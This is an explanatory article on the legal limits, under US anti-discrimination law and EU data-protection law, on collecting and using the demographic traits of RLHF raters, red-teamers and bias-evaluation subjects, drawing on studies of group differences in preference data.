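# Legal constraints on using demographic information in preference data and evaluations

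## Preference data, bias evaluations and the two kinds of discrimination claim

AI developers pay people to compare their models' answers, try to provoke harmful ones so that engineers can fix the problem, and check whether a model treats some groups worse than others. Developers often want to know these workers' race, sex, age or religion, and sometimes to control the mix, because the workers' judgments shape the model. Discrimination law limits how developers may use this information, and privacy law limits how they may collect and keep it. In the United States, Congress wrote most of the modern discrimination statutes between 1964 and 1990, with employers, landlords, lenders and schools in mind. Much of the legal analysis for people who rate chatbot answers therefore relies on analogy.

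### How raters' judgments get into a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, which makes it fluent but also leads it to reproduce the text's objectionable parts. The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks RLHF into four steps. First, raters, also called annotators or labellers, rank several outputs by some criterion, such as which is more harmful. Second, if more than one rater judged the same outputs, the developer merges their judgments, perhaps by majority vote. Third, the developer uses these records, called preference data, to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly raters would score any given output. Finally, the developer trains the language model against the reward model, so that outputs with high predicted scores become more likely.

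A small group of raters can have a large effect because the reward model trained on their choices scores vast numbers of outputs that no rater saw. Any leaning in their choices carries over into those scores. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, train on the comparisons directly, without a reward model, but the raters' choices still shape the result.

In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documents on six families of models and found that the early ones disclosed a fair amount about the raters. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used 40 contractors from the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI; 53 percent were in Southeast Asia and 17 percent in the United States. The raters in Anthropic's early work all lived in the United States, and 68 percent were White. OpenAI's documents on later models give no further details.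 Anthropic says that outside platforms engage and manage its data workers. Google says that it considers gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for some data and evaluation projects, though it's not clear whether those include preference data. It's also unclear how much human judgment still goes into the newest models, since developers now use AI feedback too and the balance between the two is unknown, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

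Whether a developer should care about the mix of its raters depends on what it wants from them. If they only apply the designers' standards to new cases, Coyne argues, the best rater is the one most likely to reproduce the designers' judgments, and a representative pool has no special value. The pool does need to be representative if the raters stand in for the public. The dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) is closer to this second case, because its 3,603 raters in five countries, hired through a labelling platform, followed their own opinions instead of a rulebook.

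Red-teaming is the attempt to make a model misbehave. It can produce preference data, as when Anthropic asked its early raters to draw harmful replies out of a model and mark the more harmful of two. Some projects choose red-teamers for their identity. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), participants probed models for bias against their own group, using stereotypes about *jibangdae*, the Korean word for provincial universities. They quickly became skilled attackers, but they also ended up more distressed and with a lower regard for their group. This is a reason for caution in giving such work to the people being stereotyped.

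A bias evaluation tests whether a model's outputs or errors differ by group. One common design changes a single detail and keeps the rest fixed. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes tests in which toxicity detectors scored the same sentence differently depending on whether the speaker was gay or straight. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) used invented job candidates with stated qualifications and demographics, and found that language models favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. These tests need no personal data because the people in them are invented. To measure how often a model errs on real people from different groups, however, evaluators need to know or guess each person's group.

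### A laboratory short of raters

Suppose a laboratory wants 1,000 US raters whose racial mix matches the adult population. Its target for Black raters is 12 percent, or 120 people. Its vendor can find only 40, though it could fill the other places several times over. If the laboratory keeps to these proportions and can't recruit more Black raters elsewhere, its panel shrinks to 333 people, since 40 is 12 percent of 333.

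Real shortages can be much worse because developers want to match more than one trait. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, started with 1,394 raters in PRISM, a public dataset that records both preferences and demographics. They looked for a panel that matched US adults on seven traits, including ethnicity, religion, education and age, to within a tenth of each target. The largest such panel had 145 people. Only 56 of them were in the United States, as the researchers had included raters from other countries to make the pool big enough. Using only that panel left 5,737 of the original 57,750 comparisons.

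Sana and colleagues proposed instead to keep every rater and give some raters' judgments more weight. Each rater's weight is their chance of being selected in a lottery over all the panels that meet the quotas. They prove that training on the weighted data has the same objective, on average, as training on panels drawn from that lottery. The two methods may still be quite different in law, because a quota at the hiring stage turns people away from paid work, whereas a weight changes only how much a finished judgment counts.

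The laboratory in the example could use demographic information at seven points.

1. Asking: it puts questions about race, sex, age or religion to its raters.
2. Selecting: it holds 120 places for Black raters and stops taking other people at 880.
3. Weighting: it hires the 40 Black raters it can find, plus 960 others, and counts each Black rater's judgments three times. Everyone else's count about 0.92 times, so the total stays at 1,000.
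4. Conditioning: it gives the reward model each rater's group as an input, so that the predicted score for the same answer can differ from one group to another.
5. Estimating: some raters decline to answer, and it guesses their race from, say, surname and address.
6. Testing: once it has a model, it compares outputs or error rates across groups.
7. Correcting: it retrains or adjusts the model because of what the test found.

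### Treatment and impact

American law has two main theories of discrimination. Both depend on a protected attribute, which is a trait that a law forbids using as the basis for certain decisions. Protected attributes vary by statute: most statutes cover race, and the lending statute also covers marital status. None of the main federal statutes covers attendance at a provincial university, so an American laboratory that picked red-teamers on that basis would face much less legal risk than one that picked them by religion.

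Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected attribute. Lawyers also call it intentional discrimination, though the intention need not be hostile. Suppose the laboratory has filled its 880 places and a White applicant arrives who has passed every test. The vendor tells her the study is full, then an hour later accepts a Black applicant with the same scores. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, a textbook chapter for readers in machine learning, describes the usual way to reason about such a case, which is to ask what would have happened if only her protected trait had been different. She would have got the work. The laboratory wanted better data and bore her no ill will, but its decision still rested on race. Most discrimination cases depend on circumstantial evidence, but a rater quota provides direct evidence because the laboratory has to write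 it down and send it to the vendor.

Disparate impact occurs when a rule that doesn't mention any group harms some groups more than others without adequate justification. OpenAI screened the InstructGPT raters partly by how much they agreed with its researchers about which content was sensitive. Suppose the laboratory's vendor does the same, and 60 percent of White applicants pass but only 35 percent of Black applicants do. A rejected Black applicant might have a claim if the test has too little to do with rating well, even though nobody looked at anyone's race. The theory comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about an employer that required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test, neither of which had much bearing on job performance. European and British law similarly distinguish between direct and indirect discrimination.

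Impact claims are weaker than they were. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel calls the government's own guidelines on impact under Title VII, the federal employment discrimination statute, unconstitutional. It would limit liability to practices that point to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The opinion states the executive branch's position but does not amend the statute, and it leaves private lawsuits and state law in place, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out.

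The two theories can conflict, as the example shows. The vendor's screening test may be one reason why Black raters are scarce, which points towards an impact claim. Reserving 120 places would fix the shortage but risk a treatment claim. The Office of Legal Counsel mainly argues that fear of impact liability pushes employers into decisions based on race. One can accept that this pressure exists without accepting the remedy, since an employer can also respond by dropping a bad test.

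The seven entry points divide in a similar way. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, compares rules about what goes into an AI system to disparate treatment, and rules about testing what comes out to disparate impact. On that reading, selecting and conditioning raise questions of disparate treatment, while a bias evaluation tests for disparate impact. Correcting is harder to classify because it begins with a finding about outcomes and often ends with a decision that takes race or sex into account.

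### Which relationships the law covers

Neither theory applies to everything a company does, because a federal discrimination claim needs a relationship that some statute covers. Title VII covers employers, employment agencies and unions. Section 1981 forbids race discrimination in making and enforcing contracts. Other statutes cover lending and housing. Title VI covers any organization that takes federal money, but it reaches only intentional discrimination. The Constitution's equal protection guarantee binds governments, so it does not directly bind a private laboratory. Coverage is uneven because Congress acted in areas of life where discrimination had done the most to hold groups down, and because its constitutional power over private conduct is limited.

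The same use of the same data can be lawful in one setting and unlawful in another. If the laboratory reserves half its rater positions for women and its raters are employees, Title VII applies. If they are genuinely independent contractors, Title VII generally does not apply, and Section 1981 does not help a rejected man because it covers race, not sex. State law may protect him. Many raters work through platforms. According to the textbook chapter, ride-hailing platforms have avoided Title VII liability while dismissing drivers over passenger ratings that may be biased.

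Someone other than a rater may also be in the covered relationship. Three distinct groups of people could have a claim.

Raters and red-teamers, including rejected applicants, have a stake in getting the work, keeping it and being paid for it. Most questions about asking for demographic information and selecting people by it concern them.

Users have a stake in how the finished product treats them. In 2022 the federal government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act because its system showed housing advertisements for mostly Black areas disproportionately to Black Facebook users, and those for mostly White areas to White users. The Act would not have applied to shoe advertisements, even if the system had sorted people in the same way.

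Other people, such as job applicants and borrowers, are affected by decisions that a model helps to make. They may never use the model or know that it exists. An employer that relies on a model is still responsible under Title VII for its hiring decisions, and the developer may also be liable. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter reports that at least one federal court has held that an AI vendor can be liable for a hiring decision as the employer's agent.

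A measure that helps one of these sets can harm a member of another. If the laboratory reserves places for Black raters, it may do so to benefit Black users, or Black applicants whose CVs the model will later read. The White rater who lost the work has the treatment claim, and a benefit to users does not automatically defeat it. The size of that benefit depends on whether raters from different groups actually judge outputs differently.

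## What rater demographics change in the data

A laboratory that chose raters by race would have to justify doing so, most likely by arguing that people from different groups judge a chatbot's output differently. The evidence for this is mixed. Researchers have found many gaps between groups' average judgments, but a rater's race, sex and age are usually weak predictors of how that person will judge a particular answer. The distinction between group averages and individual judgments matters in law because American courts distrust the assumption that members of a racial group think alike.

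### Datasets that record who the raters are

Several public datasets link each judgment to some traits of the person who made it. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, PRISM, which combines samples of 300 people each from the United States and Britain, recruited to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity, with 33 smaller studies elsewhere. The combined sample still leans towards White, Western and English-speaking people. Participants wrote their own prompts and scored answers from up to four models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Because the prompts differed, group differences in scores are hard to interpret. If Hindu and Christian participants score answers differently, they may have different tastes or may have asked about different things.

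Two other datasets at least partly avoid this problem. In DICES-350, a set of safety ratings used in *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), nearly every rater judged all 350 conversations. Meta's Community Alignment, the five-country dataset from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged. The datasets also record different traits. According to *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), PRISM covers religion and Community Alignment covers political stance, but neither covers both.

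| Dataset | Raters | Judgments | Traits on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 in 75 countries | 68,371 ratings of answers from 21 models | Age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, marital status, English proficiency, familiarity with language models, regions of birth and residence |
| DICES-350 | 104 after quality checks | 36,050 safety ratings | Age, gender, race and education, among others |
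| Community Alignment | 3,603 in five countries | 233,319 comparisons | Age, gender, ethnicity, education, political stance |

### Gaps between group averages

For *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Dorner and colleagues (2024) hired 1,000 raters, half through Prolific, which recruits study participants, and half through MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each rater saw 20 pairs of often toxic comments that were alike except for the group they mentioned, and said whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one and keep the other. They also guessed what the average American would say. The researchers deliberately picked 1,500 contentious pairs, so these raters probably disagreed more than they would have over ordinary comments.

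Raters' own opinions varied with education, age and politics. The odds of accepting unequal treatment were 0.79 times as high for raters with only a high school education as for graduates, so if 40 percent of graduates accepted it, about 35 percent of the high school group would. The odds for raters aged 38 or over were 0.85 times those for younger raters, and the odds for political independents were 0.81 times those for Democrats. Gender made no detectable difference. Race and LGBTQ+ identity had statistically significant effects only on raters' guesses about the average American. The odds of thinking that the average American would accept unequal treatment were 0.91 times as high for White raters as for non-White raters, and 1.25 times as high for LGBTQ+ raters as for others. These results give little support for choosing raters by race when a laboratory wants to know what raters themselves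 prefer.

Lerner and colleagues also trained classifiers, small by today's standards, to predict each group's answers. They had to use the guesses about the average American because the older data they added contained few personal opinions. The classifiers did not consistently do best on the group whose answers they had learned from. On a measure where 50 percent is chance, the classifier trained on non-White raters scored 55.6 percent at predicting other non-White raters' answers, while the one trained on White raters scored 58.4 percent on the same task.

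They then combined the group classifiers by vote, giving each group one vote however many raters it had. This ensemble did significantly better than a single classifier trained on all raters for 9 of 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics, and significantly worse for none. Accuracy rose from 56.5 to 60.5 percent for non-White raters and from 63.0 to 68.4 percent for White raters, so the gap between them widened slightly. Some of the gain may have nothing to do with giving groups equal weight, because combining several models often improves accuracy whatever data each was trained on.

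A more recent audit looked at reward models, which are closer to the laboratory's problem. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine of them against PRISM's raters on nine traits. For each pair of answers a rater had scored, the audit checked whether the reward model ranked them in the same order as the rater. For each trait, it then measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of agreement. Depending on the reward model, the gap was 7.8 to 16.1 percentage points for religion, 3.5 to 8.4 for ethnicity, and 0.8 to 5.6 for gender. The ethnic differences were statistically significant for all nine models and the gender differences for four.

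The gap between the highest and lowest groups tends to be larger when a trait has many small groups, as religion does. For one reward model, a gap of 10.1 points by religion was not statistically significant. PRISM is also a worldwide sample whose Black participants include people living in Africa, so a gap by ethnicity may partly reflect differences between countries. Such a gap is therefore weak evidence about Black and White raters within the United States.

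Li and colleagues also compared what participants said they wanted from a chatbot before using one. Black participants tended to give higher scores to creativity, diversity and personalisation. These differences could still reflect participants' countries rather than their race, but they don't depend on which prompts people wrote.

In the largest of these studies, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people from the United States and Britain rather than from around the world. Each participant sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once, then chose the better one or declared a tie. Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average. The average difference was 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral ranked first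 among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups.

All three authors work for Prolific, which recruits participants for studies like this one and so has a commercial interest in the result. Ranks can also exaggerate differences in taste, because many of the lower-placed models were too close to tell apart and a slight change in taste could move them several places. Still, if the pattern is right, age deserves more of a developer's attention than ethnicity, and selecting raters by ethnicity carries the greater legal risk.

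### Matching raters to the people concerned

Reviewing earlier work, Orlikowski and colleagues note that demographic effects seem strongest when the content is about the rater's own group, such as when LGBTQ+ people rate homophobic comments. This is the best argument for demographic matching, which means giving material about a group to members of that group.

*STAR* (2024), a method for red-teaming language models, tests demographic matching by having members of a group make half the attacks aimed at that group and outsiders make the other half. Two annotators then label each result, and an arbitrator steps in when they disagree. The method also matches annotators and arbitrators by expertise or demographics. Without the outsiders, a project couldn't tell whether other people would have found the same failures. Because the design needs a roughly even spread of people across groups, the developer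 has to recruit by group, which raises the legal problems of selection.

### From a group average to one rater

A real gap between two groups' average ratings can be of very little use for predicting how an individual will rate. Suppose Black raters give a set of comments an average offensiveness score of 3.2 out of 5, and other raters give it 3.0. Suppose also that scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1 point, five times the gap between the averages. With 1,000 raters in each group, a researcher would detect the gap easily. But if the researcher picked one person at random from each group, the Black rater would give the higher score only about 56 percent of the time. Group membership would account for about 1 percent of the variation between raters.

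*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, warns against inferring a person's views from a group average, an error known as the ecological fallacy. The survey also notes that demographics explain less in tasks with little social content, such as judging whether two words are similar.

Small gaps also limit what a laboratory gains by changing the mix of its raters. With the scores above, increasing the number of Black raters on the 1,000-person panel from 40 to the target of 120 would raise the panel's average score by 0.016 points on a five-point scale. The effect could be much larger on particular items, especially ones about Black people, and a laboratory may want to report each group's view separately. But it would need evidence about those items, not just a general claim that groups differ.

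### What remains after accounting for individuals

Some raters find almost everything offensive and others almost nothing. If a study has only a few dozen people from a group, a handful of unusually strict raters can make the whole group look strict. Collecting more ratings from the same people doesn't help much, because the strict raters stay strict. A sound analysis therefore estimates a baseline for each rater and tests whether group membership explains anything beyond those individual differences.

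*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) repeated an earlier analysis of offensiveness ratings with and without a personal baseline for each rater. The data were 13,036 judgments of Reddit comments by 262 people. Without baselines, Black raters scored comments 0.18 points higher than the comparison group, with a standard error of 0.04, which is highly significant. With baselines, the estimate was almost the same, at 0.19, but the standard error rose to 0.16 and the result was no longer significant. Every other significant demographic effect in the analysis also lost significance when baselines were included.

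The 262 raters were too few to settle whether race makes a difference, however many comments each of them rated. The estimate hardly moved, and a gap anywhere between about −0.13 and 0.50 points would fit the data, so this result does not prove that race makes no difference. The same doubt applies to the studies that found gaps. Lerner and colleagues describe a regression on demographic traits with no baseline for each rater, and Petrova and colleagues' statistical model has none either. Their estimates may be about right, but they are probably less certain than they look.

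Maurer and colleagues then analysed four datasets of harmful language, with baselines for raters and for comments. In two of them, no rater trait had a clear effect by itself, but some combinations of rater and text did. Older raters' scores rose more steeply with the number of hateful words, and in another dataset women appeared to give higher scores to comments containing slurs about prostitution. The result for women fits the case for matching. The method pushes small and uncertain effects towards zero, so it may have missed other effects.

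Predicting individual ratings is harder than finding an average difference between groups, and demographic traits help little with it. Orlikowski and colleagues combined five datasets, with 2,614 raters and 147,297 ratings of qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and safety. They trained a version of Llama, Meta's language model, to predict each rating from the text alone, from the text plus the rater's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus an ID number for the rater. For raters who had appeared in training, the demographic traits improved predictions a little and the ID number improved them much more. For new raters, the traits added almost nothing. The gains from traits came mainly from raters with a unique combination of them, which the model had used to identify those raters individually.

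Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, reached a similar result with a different method. They trained a model on half the raters in each dataset and tested it on the other half. Demographics generally gave small, insignificant improvements in predicting ratings, except in a survey of American political opinions, where party affiliation helped a lot. A sample of the rater's own past judgments helped in all four large datasets. They also grouped raters by the values their judgments implied. In DICES, two such clusters kept 60 percent of the useful information about raters, and such clusters predicted ratings better than demographic groupings of similar size. A laboratory that wants raters who disagree with one another may find them more reliably with a short trial task than by asking about race.

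It's also unclear how much information about individuals improves a model. Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later to try four models without knowing which was which. The four were an ordinary Llama model, the same model tuned on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, one tuned to each participant's own ratings, and one given a description of the participant in its instructions. People preferred the two tuned models, but the personal one was only marginally better than the pooled one. This is encouraging for developers who collect ratings from a diverse group and train a single model on them. But the experiment had no model tuned on a narrow group of raters, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from diversity.

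All the weak results may understate the differences between raters, because raters can disagree only about the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* includes a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, who chose between answers written to reflect opposing values, such as a religious and a secular response to grief. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when the researchers drew four answers from a typical model, usually none leaned towards traditional values. Ratings of such sets will make people look more alike than they are. When the researchers asked the model for deliberately varied answers instead, it became much easier to train models towards any of the values they tested. A developer can do this without knowing anyone's race, but still needs some raters who prefer the less common answers.

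### Three roles for raters

Whether any of these findings justifies selecting raters by demographics depends on the raters' role. Coyne distinguishes three roles, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

In the extension role, raters only apply the designers' standards, so demographic balance has no special value. OpenAI's researchers described InstructGPT in roughly these terms, saying they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Coyne accepts that a pool chosen for this role may well lean towards people who resemble the designers. But a developer doesn't need to select for resemblance, because it can test directly whether a rater agrees with the designers.

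Raters in the evidence role help the designers answer questions, which Coyne separates into two kinds. For factual questions, such as whether a medication dose is correct, expertise matters. For others, he draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position affects what they are able to notice. People who live with a certain kind of harm may foresee it where outsiders would not. This is a reason to want a diverse pool, which includes a wide range of people, rather than a representative one, which matches the population's proportions. The distinction could decide the laboratory's case, because forty Black raters may be enough to reveal harms that others would miss, even though they are only a third of the number needed for proportional representation.

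The other kind of question is about what a community thinks, for example whether most people would find a joke offensive. The ratings then work like an opinion poll, and Coyne's default is a pool that roughly mirrors the community. The ecological fallacy isn't a problem here, because a poll estimates an average rather than any one person's view. But if two groups give nearly the same answers, changing their shares of the pool will barely improve the estimate.

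The argument that a representative pool gives raters authority doesn't depend on groups disagreeing, so none of the studies above could refute it. Coyne compares the raters to a "mini-legislature" whose decisions have authority because its members represent the public and the company has agreed to be guided by them. People could object to a legislature drawn from one part of the population even if its members voted exactly as everyone else would have.

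Few companies would find the role's conditions easy to meet. The company must give the raters' decisions real weight, and it can't drop people for disagreeing with its staff. Coyne warns that a developer may advertise its raters as independent while keeping control, and so appear less responsible for the model's behaviour. He also wants the raters chosen at random. A large random sample would roughly match the population without any racial quota if people from each group were equally willing to take part.

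Coyne recommends giving raters different roles for different tasks. He would leave a chatbot's tone largely to its designers, consult community standards about offensive language, and give raters authority only over matters such as whether the chatbot should take a side in a political controversy. A lab that followed this advice would want demographic balance for different reasons in different tasks, and would have no reason to want it in some.

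## Asking raters for their race, sex and other traits

A laboratory that wants to balance its panel, or to learn whether groups judge differently, has to find out its raters' demographic traits. American employment law usually allows an employer to ask about them, and liability comes from how the employer uses the answers. Lending law is stricter and bars most such questions. European law regulates recording the information, so a company needs a legal ground to record someone's ethnicity even if nobody ever acts on it.

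### Questions to job applicants

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces Title VII against private employers. In an informal staff letter, the EEOC (2002) explained that an employer doesn't automatically violate Title VII by asking about race, religion, sex or national origin, as long as it asks every applicant. But the question can become evidence of discrimination, because employers usually ask for information on an application form in order to use it. An employer accused of discrimination would therefore generally have to show that it didn't use the answers to select anyone, or that the question concerned a valid criterion for the job.

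Suppose the laboratory's vendor asks applicants for their race at the start of sign-up, then tells a White applicant that the study is full. The rejection may have had nothing to do with her race, but because the vendor asked about race first, it will need to give a nondiscriminatory reason for turning her away.

The standard precaution is to keep the answers from whoever selects the applicants. On paper forms, employers did this with a tear-off sheet. In *Robinson v. Adams*, a 1987 case that the letter cites, a federal appeals court found no violation where the person screening applications didn't know the plaintiff's race, which appeared only on a separate sheet. A later EEOC letter (2008) adds that answering must be voluntary and that employers must keep the answers confidential. *Pre-Employment Inquiries and Race*, the EEOC's standing guidance, says employers shouldn't ask about race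 at all without a legitimate business need. They could probably never justify asking by telephone, presumably because the interviewer would hear the answer.

A rating project can often do better than a tear-off sheet, because it may not need the answers until the work is over. The laboratory can accept raters on their test scores, give each one a random number, and invite them to fill in a demographic form when they finish, with the same pay whether or not they answer. A separate team holds the table that links numbers to traits. This lets the laboratory compare how groups judge, but it doesn't work for filling a quota, since whoever reserves 120 places has to know each applicant's race before deciding whom to accept.

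Employers may not ask applicants whether they have a disability or how severe it is, and the 2002 letter treats a question about an applicant's medical history as an automatic violation. With a few narrow exceptions, a project that hires its raters as employees therefore can't ask about disability on the application form, even if it asks about race and sex there.

These letters are informal, and no court seems to have applied them to people who rate chatbots. The main federal statute for freelance raters is Section 1981, which has no rule about asking for these traits. A question about race could still be used as evidence that a laboratory refused someone a contract because of their race.

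### Fewer official reasons to ask

The EEOC's guidance gives two examples of a legitimate need: affirmative action, and tracking which applicants get through each stage of hiring. Both became weaker in 2026. On June 30 the agency rescinded its 40-year-old affirmative action guidelines, the trade publication HR Dive (2026) reported. Three weeks later it proposed to abolish six workforce reports, including the EEO-1, in which large private employers have counted their employees by race, sex and type of job every year since 1966.

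In the proposed rule, the EEOC (2026) argues that employers could easily misuse such statistics. Like the Office of Legal Counsel, it worries that employers will favour some applicants to avoid trouble. It adds that an employer whose figures show no imbalance may wrongly conclude that it has nothing to fix. The agency also argues that when government orders companies to sort their employees by race, it must satisfy strict scrutiny, the constitutional test for racial classifications by government. That test requires a compelling interest and narrowly tailored means. The agency considers collecting figures from every large employer too broad, since most have not been accused of wrongdoing. It would still demand the same data when investigating a particular complaint.

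The constitutional argument has little bearing on a private laboratory that chooses to ask its raters, because no government is compelling it. The argument about misuse does apply, since people who have a file of raters' races are tempted to manage the racial mix. But the agency's examples are mostly of employers acting on demographic numbers. In one of them, *Duvall v. Novant Health*, a federal appeals court agreed in 2024 that a jury could find that a hospital company had fired a White man because of his race or sex during a drive to diversify its leadership. An employer can record its staff's demographics without acting on them, so the case is better evidence against demographic targets than against demographic records.

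The agency's complaint about the categories is more useful to researchers. The agency counted people with origins in Southeast Asia as White in some reports in the early 1970s and as Asian by 1978. The present categories group Koreans and Indians together, so a laboratory that copies them can't tell whether its Korean and Indian raters disagree.

The proposal had a public hearing in August 2026 and does not yet bind anyone. According to the employers' association DirectEmployers (2026), federal contractors must keep filing until a final rule takes effect, and a separate duty to keep demographic records on hiring, under guidelines from 1978, is unaffected. The EEOC plans to rescind that duty too, according to the law firm Seyfarth. Littler's *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* (2026) reports that a new Colorado law will require private employers with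 at least 100 workers to send EEO-1 data to the state from July 2027, regardless of any federal changes.

If the federal duties end, employers can still lawfully run voluntary surveys, provided that they don't use the answers in their decisions. But they will lose an easy way to explain why they asked. A laboratory whose raters are all freelancers never really had that explanation, because the duties concern employees and job applicants.

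### A ban on asking in lending

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau now writes the rules that implement it, known as Regulation B. One of these, *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, bars a lender from asking about the race, colour, religion, national origin or sex of an applicant, or of anyone else in connection with a credit transaction. The ban on discrimination is broader and also covers age, marital status and income from public assistance, as the Federal Reserve Board noted when it revised the rules in 2003. A lender may therefore ask an applicant's age, though the law limits how it can use the answer.

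The argument for the ban is that a loan officer who doesn't know an applicant's traits can't act on them. But the ban also makes it hard to tell whether a lender treats groups differently. Regulators decided that this drawback was too serious for home loans, where lenders must ask applicants about race, ethnicity and sex so that the authorities can monitor the lenders.

Whether the ban would apply to raters depends on whether anyone is seeking credit. It probably doesn't apply if a bank pays people to score invented conversations about loans, but it probably does if the bank asks real applicants their race while having them rate the chatbot that has just explained their refusal. No court appears to have decided either case.

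The main exception for a lender that wants to check itself is the self-test. The lender may ask about the forbidden traits if it tells people when it asks that they don't have to answer, that it is monitoring its own compliance with the Act, and that federal law forbids it to discriminate based on their answer or refusal to answer. If it plans to infer missing answers from people's appearance or surnames, it must tell them that too.

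The CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* defines a self-test as a study designed and used specifically to determine how well a lender complies with the Act. The test must produce facts that the lender can't get from its existing files. Sending in matched pairs of fictitious applicants would qualify, but a statistical analysis of old loan files would not. If a lender tests itself voluntarily, neither a regulator nor an applicant can use the results to prove a violation of the Act. The lender loses this privilege if it publishes any of the results, or if it fails to take suitable corrective action after finding a likely violation. This would be awkward for AI developers who like to report their bias evaluations publicly, because a bank that put its self-test results in a chatbot's public documentation would lose the privilege.

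The CFPB rewrote parts of Regulation B in 2026, effective July 21, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). It removed the "effects test" (the regulation's term for disparate impact), narrowed the rule against discouraging applicants, and restricted special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of these changes lifts the ban on asking or abolishes the self-test.

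In *12 CFR Part 1002*, its overview of the regulation, the CFPB takes the position that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't recognise liability for disparate impact. If so, a study that only measures unequal results may no longer count as a test of compliance with the Act, and a lender that asked about race to run it could fall outside the self-test exception. A test for different treatment, such as one with matched pairs, is safer.

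### Special categories in Europe

An American laboratory that recruits raters through a European office or vendor has to consider European law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person, and it requires a lawful ground, such as consent or a legitimate interest, for collecting even a name. Article 9 also forbids processing "special categories" of data unless one of its listed exceptions applies. These categories are racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone.

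Sex and age are not on the GDPR's list of special categories of data. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) explains that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on both grounds, so the law can forbid rejecting someone because of a trait and still treat that trait as ordinary data when a company records it. A company needs only the ordinary lawful ground to record a European rater's sex, but it also needs an exception to record her religion.

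A rating project would naturally rely on the exception for explicit consent. Consent has to be freely given, and European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. A freelance rater who can skip the question and still do the work at the same pay is freer to refuse, which is another reason to accept raters before asking. A practical drawback is that raters can withdraw their consent. Another exception covers scientific research and statistics, but it depends on a basis in EU or national law, and a company tuning a commercial product can't assume that it qualifies.

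Leaving religion and politics off the form may not keep the data outside Article 9 of the GDPR. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Article 9 also covers information from which someone could deduce a person's sexual orientation, such as the name of a partner. Some preference data might be covered too, because a rater who always picks the religious answer to questions about grief reveals something about her beliefs. No court has said whether Article 9 applies to a record of such choices.

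### The AI Act's permission for bias work

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, allowed providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, to process special categories of data when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The maker of a general chatbot could not rely on this exception.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced Article 10(5) with a broader Article 4a. The change took effect on July 27, 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI* (2026) from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Article 4a keeps the permission for providers of high-risk systems and extends it to companies that deploy them, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, including chatbots. For this wider group, the bias must be likely to affect health or safety,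 harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Nobody in the wider group has to look for such bias, but those who do may use sensitive data under six conditions.

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. Technical limits prevent re-use, and the company applies up-to-date security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes.
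3. Only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data, and the company documents their access.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
5. The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

In the regulation's preamble, the European Union calls bias detection and correction a substantial public interest. Article 9 of the GDPR has an exception for processing that serves such an interest under EU or national law. A company that meets the conditions can therefore rely on that exception instead of each person's consent, although the rest of the GDPR still applies.

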